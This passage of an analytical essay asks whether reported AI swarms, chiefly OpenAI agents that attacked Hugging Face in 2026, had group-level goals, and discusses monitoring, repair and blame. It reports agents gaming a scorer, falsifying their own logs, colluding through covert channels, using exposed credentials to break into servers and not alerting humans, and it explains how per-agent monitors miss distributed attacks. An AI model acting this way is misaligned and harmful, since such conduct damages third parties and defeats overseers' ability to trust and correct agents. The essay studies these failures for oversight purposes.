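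A fair test of the two explanations would have to vary the circumstances. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies groups whose members must each contribute something to prevent a shared loss. When all the members are copies of one model, agents that respond to the size of the loss can behave exactly like agents that follow a fixed rule, and the difference appears only when the researchers change the situation.

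The engineer should therefore look for cases where her two forecasts differ widely. Suppose the forecast based on a goal always gives the expected choice a 90 percent probability, the simulation gives it 95 percent, and 95 percent is correct. She would need to observe about 180 choices, on average, before the evidence favored the simulation by 20 to 1. In the date library, by contrast, a single weakened test shifted the odds almost tenfold.

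## What did the logs of the Hugging Face attack show?

The engineer can set up obstacles for her date library and see which forecast does better, but the largest real case so far was an accident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders read most of what the agents had written, including their reasoning. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

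### Four days on a message board

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents can exploit security flaws. Each agent gets a target program with a specified flaw and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the agent broke in. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

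On the evening of July 8, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that many agents installed software packages from the same repository, and that it could create folders there whose names the others could read. It used a folder name to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so each could have submitted the right one without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to build easier versions of their targets, alter their own records and find out how the scorer worked. The board's founder handed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent gave out hundreds of assignments.

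Some agents tried to get private data from Hugging Face that might contain clues about the scorer. On July 10, one of them found working login credentials that people had exposed online. On July 11, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. Early on July 12, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and by then they hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

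### What it took to read the records

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After piecing the fragments together, they counted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to finish them. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, which used roughly $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript.

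METR calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI analysts produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight what mattered. The investigators spot-checked what they could and accepted much of the rest. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

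The analysts also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR worried that this made the agents look better coordinated than they were. Such an error would wrongly strengthen the case for ascribing a goal to the whole group.

The findings changed considerably when the investigators received fuller records. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later estimated that these contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI added all the ExploitGym runs in which a simple search found a mention of the board. The investigators could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them.

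One of the investigators' corrections concerns group-level goals. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in the messages, and they at first took it for a phase in one of the agents' large collective projects. With a larger set of transcripts, they discovered that it was usually the name of the founder's successor, and that what had looked like a group following a plan in stages was usually one busy agent.

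The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, or at least 96, an agent had made the record show a false command or result. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but its automated search missed some, including one by the board's founder, and METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. An engineer normally checks everything else against the logs, but here changing the logs was one of the agents' goals.

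The investigators still didn't have quite full access. OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident, so they couldn't restart a run, change one message and see what happened. Their seven agreed questions didn't include how the behavior arose in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The agreed period formally began on June 26, but nearly everything they read came from those seven days. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report before publication, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text.

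### What the design explains

Much of what happened can be explained without a group-level goal. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which gave many agents a reason to look for a way to cheat. The package repository didn't separate its users, so agents could see traces of one another. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at about the same time, some with budgets that lasted for days. The attack probably couldn't have happened without all three conditions.

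The intended design, however, would have been a poor guide to how the agents behaved. No controller connected them, so someone reading the plans would have predicted thousands of separate runs. But the repository was never designed to keep users apart, and someone who checked what it permitted could have discovered a channel between the agents, though whether they would use it depended on the models.

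On May 12, during training at OpenAI, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach, reasoned that another agent might have it, and left a note in the repository asking for it. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, finding such notes often led other agents to realize that they could use the service to collaborate. Staff traced a June 27 monitoring alert to agents using the repository as a message board, and advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

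After the agents' traffic crashed the repository on July 4, OpenAI removed a shared credential, blocked the vulnerable paths and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on July 7. By the next day, new agents were leaving messages in a different way.

These repairs made sense from the design stance, since they closed the routes that agents had used. Someone who thought the agents wanted one another's help would have expected them to look for another route. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the board was, so they may have lacked information more than the right stance. OpenAI also says the research model had been trained while the earlier board was in use. A habit the model acquired then would explain why the board came back after a complete change of agents, and a habit like that belongs to each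 copy of the model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded this was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

### The check that didn't exist

OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no scorer that read transcripts, so any agent on the board could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it had worked out. The agents carried on for days instead, although an observer who knew the scoring code and that the agents had the flags would have predicted that they would submit them and stop.

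The agents' actions make sense only in light of their false belief. They put great effort into altering records that nobody was going to check. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its flag, because they assumed the scorer would look for the first place the flag appeared in the transcript. They also warned newcomers not to look at the correct answer to their own task.

Dennett's recipe requires a special explanation for any false belief, and the agents' false belief about the scorer has a good one. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They couldn't easily find out that they were wrong, because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. New agents then learned about the supposed check from the board.

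All of this is in the logs, as a defender of the redundancy argument can point out, but METR found it by reading the messages for their meaning. The belief then explains behavior that looks pointless from the scoring code alone. It also suggests that a poisoned agent would probably have submitted its flag if it had learned from a source it trusted that nobody would read its transcript. OpenAI could have tried this, but METR had no way to test it because the model had been deactivated.

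None of this requires the group itself to have a belief. METR sometimes writes that "the board believed" the scorer would check, but it's enough that each agent believed it.

The logs were less decisive about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report says they had inferred that the company might host models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, partly because many of them were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution. One of its AI analysts went through the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled every motive it found:

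| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

When the analyst had to choose a main motive for each agent, it judged about 60 to be mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 in solutions or other runs. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. So two organizations with access to the agents' reasoning emphasized different goals. The difference matters for prediction, because an agent that wants a solution should lose interest once it's sure none exists, while one that wants to fool the scorer should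 keep going, as many of these did.

### One mind or many?

CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* quotes David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development. To explain how AI swarms work in general, he compared them to a colony of bees, in which all activity serves the survival and reproduction of the hive. He said the bee colony "may even be better viewed as having one single mind".

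METR's language is more cautious. It often puts "collective" and "peers" in quotation marks, and says that the agents with impossible tasks "had a common objective", which is a claim about the members. But it also describes milestones that "the 'board' achieved" and that agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

One of those milestones is the best evidence for a group-level goal. Since agents stopped running when they submitted, none of them could watch the scorer at work. An agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small script that would send a message to the board when the scorer started. The agent that left the script would gain nothing from it and might fail its own task if the script malfunctioned. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on July 9 but learned little. On July 11, after many more failures, a volunteer, helped by half a dozen other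 agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer. However, 49903 deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high for the likely benefit.

The project succeeded even though its inventor had backed out and its staff had changed several times. One well-placed agent's goal, together with other agents' willingness to take assignments, explains this persistence, although a goal that belonged to the group would also be expected to survive such changes. METR found that the project had largely stopped after the first morning. It revived because the founder's successor decided it was a priority, put one agent after another in charge and told them to recruit volunteers. The successor was poisoned and needed a way past the scorer for its own task.

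That agent sent only about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active, and in a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents' readiness to risk their own tasks looks more like hive behavior. Some volunteered to take down their own target programs, which they had no way of restoring, to see whether a modified version would load instead. METR saw hardly any trading of favors and no attempts to free-ride. Yet the volunteers usually had little to lose. Many were poisoned or almost out of budget, and recruiters looked for such agents. One agent with a large budget left hesitated over such an experiment until others urged it on, and then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Here "our" refers to that one agent, but someone who saw only this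 line could easily mistake its reasoning for the group's.

A single rational mind would also use up its least valuable parts first, so the choice of volunteers doesn't show whether to treat the board as one agent or several. The arguments between agents are more informative. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take down its target, reasoning that "We should obey collective", and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter replied that KAM1196A was already poisoned and would lose nothing, while the information could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the rest and seems to have agreed, though METR didn't confirm that it followed through. The delay and the need for persuasion are unsurprising if KAM1196A wanted both to pass its task and to help its peers, but someone who treated the board as one agent wouldn't have expected them.

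KAM1196A believed in a collective and believed that it owed the collective something. An engineer would have to know this to predict what it would do. But she could attribute the belief to KAM1196A without sharing it, just as someone who doesn't believe in God can predict that a churchgoer will be at church on Sunday.

But persuasion doesn't rule out a group agent, and the board, unlike the DeepMind swarm, had rules for settling disagreements. Agents could claim ownership of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent first. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, and the first agent complied. An observer who expected the board to do anything to understand the scorer would have predicted this wrongly. In another case, an agent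 gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. The rules worked well enough to make a group agent conceivable, but one agent's scruples decided the email case.

The agents also agreed far more than those in the DeepMind swarm did. Of the 533 that were on the board when the attack took off, over 90 percent soon joined. METR found one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Many others recognized that it was out of bounds but continued. Only three to six considered telling a human, and none did.

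Because the agents agreed so much, "the board wants to find out how the scorer works" is a fairly accurate description of those days, and much shorter than the 70,000 messages. But 97 of the 100 agents in the table apparently wanted the same thing individually, so the description tells someone who knows the members' goals almost nothing new. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, with the same kind of task and access to the same messages, so we would expect them to reach similar conclusions. Their training may also explain their helpfulness. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, and Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the research model's training made it more persistent and collaborative than many others. METR didn't investigate how much this contributed.

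The mass shutdown on July 12 does not settle whether the goal belonged to the group. If it did, the remaining agents should have replaced their lost coordinators and continued the attack. Instead, the attack wound down, and some agents went back to hacking OpenAI's package repository. But a group with a goal might also have changed course after losing so many agents at once and learning so little about the scorer from the attack.

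### Posts without the reasoning behind them

Another set of OpenAI's agents apparently left a public record, which shows how much the private reasoning contributed. Collusion.wiki's analysts found about 18,000 posts, most of them on an old German-language wiki that hardly anyone still used. They believe these agents were distinct from those that attacked Hugging Face. The final reports from OpenAI and METR don't explicitly mention the wiki.

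As far as the analysts can tell, the agents had to look up facts on the web in several timed rounds. They could read web pages but weren't supposed to be able to write to them. They found a way to, and from June 16 large numbers of them used the wiki to share answers and find out which questions were coming next. Many agents got questions that others had already answered. The agents made around 13,000 edits in a week and stopped abruptly on June 22, the day after people who appear to be OpenAI employees first visited the site.

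The analysts had neither the code nor the prompts, and had to infer even who ran the agents. The evidence pointing to OpenAI includes the names the agents gave themselves, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and the fact that 98.5 percent of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. The analysts still don't know whether the tasks were part of training or a test. But the agents' goal was fairly obvious, because they posted answers and asked for the next question. As in Dennett's examples, ascribing goals worked for people who knew little about the design.

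It worked less well for finer questions. The analysts couldn't see the agents' written reasoning, and say they would probably learn much more about motives and strategy from it. They define "collude" by the agents' behavior, as cooperating for an advantage on their task in a way their developers hadn't intended. From posts alone, it's hard to tell whether an agent shared an answer because it expected something in return, wanted to help, or was copying the page above. The Hugging Face investigators could at least look for the difference between an agent that gave in under pressure and one that volunteered.

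Outsiders can also get the target of a deception wrong. CBS News wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had divided up the work of hiding their tracks from human researchers. In the transcripts that METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their records were always trying to fool the automated scorer, and they only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by people. An observer who saw the altered records without the reasoning could easily have drawn the more alarming conclusion that the agents were hiding from people. METR's conclusion rests on searches by AI analysts that it didn't fully trust, so it couldn't rule out that the searches had missed stronger examples.

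## Which oversight tasks need group-level goals, and which need the design?

Whether OpenAI's agents wanted to fool a scorer or hide from people matters to anyone guarding against the next swarm. An overseer must forecast what a collective will do in new conditions, choose what to monitor, repair faults and decide who is responsible for any harm. Attributing a goal to the group helps much more with some of these tasks than with others.

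### Forecasting behavior in new conditions

Suppose the engineer is thinking of letting her two workers install software packages from the internet. Her logs contain no run in which they could do this, and her code shows only that they now can. A colleague who ascribes to the collective the goal of finishing the library can immediately predict that it will use any package that gets it there sooner. He can make forecasts like this about untested conditions without paying for a run.

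Some AI safety researchers who accept much of Dennett's account still object to relying on it for oversight. They worry about systems that do something new after deployment. If calling a system an agent means only that ascribing goals to it has predicted its behavior well, the evidence comes entirely from conditions already observed, none of which included a catastrophe. Past success also doesn't explain why the ascriptions worked, and without that explanation we have no reason to expect them to keep working in new conditions.

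The colleague's forecast has this weakness. In fifty past runs, the workers wrote all the code themselves, which was the only way to make the tests pass. That fits "it wants to write a good date library" and "it wants the tests to pass with as little work as possible" equally well, so he can't tell from those runs what the workers will do once they can install packages. The first goal would lead them to keep writing code, and the second would lead them to install somebody else's date library and put a thin wrapper around it.

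Defenders of the intentional stance answer that we can require a goal to predict behavior in new conditions too. But they concede that finding such a goal takes further assumptions about how the system works inside or what its training tends to produce. That seems right, so forecasting from goals also takes some knowledge of the design. In this case, some of that knowledge comes from the reviewer's prompt, which requires passing tests and complete documentation but doesn't mention where the code comes from. The loop will therefore probably approve a wrapper.

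The objection also applies to forecasts made without goals, because the engineer's estimate that 90 percent of runs end in approval comes from old conditions. She can observe the new condition by running the collective with a closed copy of a package store. She can't test everything, but the colleague's two goals help her choose what to test. They lead to different predictions about packages, so a trial with packages is worth running.

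Sometimes nobody can run the trial that would answer a question. In DT Next's *The fix isn't hard*, a former OpenAI safety employee asks whether the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have respected any boundary at all, and whether they would have taken down a hospital's computers. The explanation "They wanted to understand the scorer" isn't enough to answer this, because it leaves out what they would have refused to do for that purpose. The transcripts aren't enough either, because they show hundreds of agents joining a break-in and one agent vetoing an email as social engineering, but nothing involving a hospital. The trial would require putting the same models into a simulated hospital network, and OpenAI has deactivated the main model.

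### Will rogue swarms become more ambitious?

In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation forecast that rogue swarms, groups of agents that coordinate without permission, would have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. This appears to be a forecast about group-level goals, and its argument loosely follows an earlier one from Redwood Research. The argument improves on simply fitting a goal to past behavior because it includes three mechanisms that would make swarms ambitious.

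The Foundation calls the first of these formation. An ambitious goal requires more computing power and access, so an agent that has one is more likely to fail on its own and look for help. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals. If 60 percent of the ambitious agents and 10 percent of the others get stuck, and every stuck agent joins the same swarm, the swarm will have 60 ambitious members and 90 modest ones. Ambitious agents then make up 40 percent of the swarm, compared with 10 percent of all agents. The swarm is more ambitious than agents in general, but no more ambitious than its members were when they joined, because no agent has changed its goal.

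Drift could take it further. If agents in a swarm occasionally acquire new goals, an ambitious goal may spread faster than a modest one because it gives its holder more reason to influence other agents. The Foundation considers this more speculative.

Selection works on whole swarms. When overseers or accidents wipe some out, the survivors will tend to be the more persistent and better hidden ones. The Foundation infers that they will also be more ambitious, but this inference looks weak because a swarm can be very persistent about something trivial, as were the agents who rebuilt their message board to get past a test scorer.

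The Foundation admits that the Hugging Face attack provides mixed evidence. The agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck, as formation predicts, and they set up a new board after OpenAI erased the old one, as selection predicts. But they kept to the modest aim of passing their evaluation and showed no sign of drifting toward a larger one. Even the favorable evidence is weak. Many agents got stuck because their tasks were impossible, not because their aims were ambitious, and a habit learned in training could explain the new board.

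All three mechanisms concern individual agents and their circumstances, such as which agents get stuck, what they ask of one another and which groups somebody shuts down. None requires the swarm itself to want anything. To check the forecast, an overseer would compare what agents wanted before they joined with what they wanted a week later. The overseer would need logs and would have to attribute goals to individual members. A group-level goal appears only in the conclusion, "swarms will become more ambitious", as a convenient summary of how the members' goals have changed.

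### Choosing what to monitor

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that the hacking group GTG-1002 had used its Claude models in a cyber espionage campaign. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the hackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks and give them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the whole system. The Foundation also cites Makins and colleagues, who showed that monitoring each agent's record separately fails against such attacks.

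The date library could be misused in the same way. Suppose someone has the planner ask worker A for a function that reads a customer's settings file and worker B for a function that sends error reports to an outside address. Both requests are ordinary, and a monitor that reads one worker's transcript at a time will approve both. If the settings file contains passwords and the error reports include the file's contents, the finished library will send the passwords to that address.

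*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) warns that agents may combine into a group with dangerous capabilities that no single agent has. A monitor therefore has to look at the tasks together and ask what they are for, which is a question from the intentional stance. But the answer doesn't have to be a goal of the group. In the espionage campaign, the tasks served the hackers' aim, which none of the agents needed to share or know about.

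A monitor that checks agents one at a time also has trouble with failures that happen together. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents misbehaves on one day in a thousand. If they do so independently, there will be about one case a day, and almost never twenty. But if something they share causes them all to misbehave at once, there may be 999 days without a case and then a day with a thousand, even though each agent's own record looks the same as it would if the failures were independent.

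The Foundation thinks AI companies underestimate this risk. It describes two routes: agents may pass a bad idea to one another, or many agents may encounter the same thing in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository. An overseer can find these routes by checking the design for which agents run on the same model, read the same files or can leave traces for others to find. This doesn't require ascribing a goal to the group. The Foundation also recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another family, so that the same trigger doesn't affect both.

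But the design an overseer has on file may leave out some of the routes by which agents interact. According to the Foundation, the UK AI Security Institute announced on August 4, 2026 that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories, and had used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also includes threats that arise when agents affect one another indirectly through a shared environment, and warns that spreading activity over many agents helps attackers evade oversight.

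A supposed goal is useful here even if it turns out to be wrong. An overseer can list the places where the agents could leave messages if they wanted to reach one another, then check what the software allows in each. She doesn't have to believe that the agents want to do this.

The Foundation warns that having an AI grader read the combined record won't solve the problem if training still rewards the bad behavior, because the models will be under pressure to misbehave less visibly or to collude in hiding it from the grader. Testing before release also concentrates on single agents. The only multi-agent tests the Foundation found in the documents that AI companies publish with new models were Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent ability for Anthropic's Opus 5.

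### Repairing a fault

The collective working on the date library keeps approving versions that get leap years wrong. "It wants approval, and approval doesn't require correct leap years" is a good diagnosis, because the engineer then knows to compare what she wanted with what the loop accepts instead of blaming whichever worker wrote the faulty line.

But she can't repair the collective by changing what it wants, because there is no one place where that is stored. The nearest thing is the controller's variable `goal`. She could change its text to "a date library that is correct for all dates", but the reviewer's prompt would still say to approve when the tests pass and the documentation is complete. A more reliable repair adds an agent that writes new tests in each round, just before the review:

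```
    new_tests = tester(goal, files)
    save(new_tests, "tests")
    verdict = reviewer(goal, files)
```

The repair consists of three lines of code, a prompt and a permission change. The engineer prompts the tester to write tests for dates that the existing tests don't cover, and removes the workers' permission to change the tests folder, since they might otherwise delete the new tests.

The diagnosis becomes useful again after the engineer makes the change. If the collective still wants approval, she can consider the easiest way to get it now. For example, a worker could write code that recognizes the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. She can search for this in new runs, which she might not have thought to do if she had only checked that her two new lines worked.

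Some faults come from the model. If the workers try to cheat on tests under every prompt the engineer can think of, only the company that trained the model can remove the habit. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a fault of this kind in Vending Bench Arena. After Anthropic introduced training to make Claude resistant to hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to that training and to other training specific to business tasks. When it left both out for Opus 4.8, the behavior disappeared. "It wants profit by any means" would have described the behavior well, but Anthropic couldn't have used that description to identify which training to remove.

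METR wants companies to routinely look for causes of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal METR published soon after OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face. Companies would record incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. A METR report of May 2026 had already documented 44 incidents of deliberate misbehavior by agents.

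The questions METR wants answered draw on both stances. Investigators would ask what "motives" drove the misbehavior, how the agent's reasoning changed along the way, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then ask which training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned repair would reliably remove the cause. A motive therefore needs its own explanation, which lies in training and the conditions of use.

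Access to all the code, prompts and logs wouldn't be enough for this. METR asks that investigators also be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests ablation, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the behavior still appears. A full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation into the Hugging Face attack fell well short of this standard because the investigators could neither run the main model nor examine its training.

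None of METR's questions, as The Decoder reports them, is about what a group wants as one agent. The Foundation comes closer with two overlapping accounts of the attack. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or we can treat the swarm itself as an agent that was worse than its members. The choice of account makes little difference to the repair, because under either one OpenAI can close the channel, change the prompts or train the models differently.

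### Assigning responsibility

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel started an argument about blame in September 2026 with his essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described the Hugging Face attack as the work of three successive AI civilizations and called two important agents Philip and Alexander. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI's report nor METR's mentions civilizations. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* objects that such words can shift responsibility for the attack from a company to the AI it built.

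Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes two of Patel's critics. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model didn't want to escape and that people should look at the race between AI companies, which gives the companies a strong incentive to neglect security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth feared that Patel's language would distract attention from OpenAI's lax isolation of the agents and lax testing procedures. He also feared the language would lead some people to think the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights.

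Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words such as "intention" and "motivation" when nobody could make sense of the behavior without them. The transcripts support this, at least for individual agents and their false belief about the scorer. But his reply is about explanation, and the critics were mostly worried about blame. We can say that a dog wanted to bite the postman and still hold its owner responsible for leaving the gate open.

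The worry also applies to single models. In July, before anyone outside had read the transcripts, the media researcher Johannes Klingebiel objected to the phrase "going rogue" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. He thought it let OpenAI blame the model instead of admitting that it had botched its own experiment. Neither he nor Patel's critics offered evidence that readers blame a company less after reading such language. It is plausible that they do, and researchers could test this fairly easily by giving people two versions of the same news story.

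Refusing to describe the group at all also causes problems. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, which isn't possible when the cause is spread over thousands of interactions. If one agent finds a password, another posts it and a third uses it, each has contributed little, and describing each agent separately may never identify one that attacked Hugging Face.

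We can usually trace an engineered collective's decision through its design to a person. The three agents' votes on separate questions, for example, added up to accepting a change that each agent would have rejected. None of them is the author of that decision, but we don't need to treat the group as a fourth agent to find one. The engineer chose to count the votes question by question, and she could have counted the agents' conclusions instead.

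The Blog of the APA (2025) presents a similar view of companies. Drawing on work by Matthew Da Silva, it describes a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody meets all the usual conditions for responsibility: control over what happened, relevant knowledge and a reasonable alternative. It suggests that such gaps are probably uncommon, because the company that deploys an AI system typically controls the system's goals, safeguards, monitoring and procedures for reporting problems.

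OpenAI meets most of these conditions for the Hugging Face attack. It launched the agents and could have isolated them better. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds that OpenAI had intentionally switched off monitoring systems for these evaluations and used models that refused fewer cyber requests. Knowledge is the doubtful condition, because the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant the message board was. But people are often responsible for what they should have known, and staff had traced an alert to the board two weeks before the attack.

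Harder cases will come when agents from several companies meet on the open internet and no single company sets the rules. Describing the group as a whole may then be the only way to see that there was one harmful event rather than a thousand trivial ones, but it still wouldn't give us anyone to hold responsible. Some philosophers think that corporations can be morally responsible in their own right, and that AI systems might be too under certain conditions. But a corporation has money to pay damages and still exists after the verdict, whereas the Hugging Face swarm had no money and its agents lasted only as long as their runs.

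Finding the people behind a design requires records. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Suppliers must also document how a system works and how they tested it, and authorities can ask for the documents. An investigator would therefore get much of the design and a record of events. But the Act doesn't expressly require anyone to keep agents' messages to one another or their written reasoning, where METR found the false belief about the scorer.

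The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for some high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for others to August 2, 2028. The high-risk logging duties probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face agents anyway, because the agents were taking part in an internal test and the Act exempts most research and testing that companies do before they put a system on the market. The Act has separate rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. Social Europe criticizes these rules for concentrating on testing individual models, much as regulators before the financial crisis examined individual banks and missed the danger in the system as a whole.
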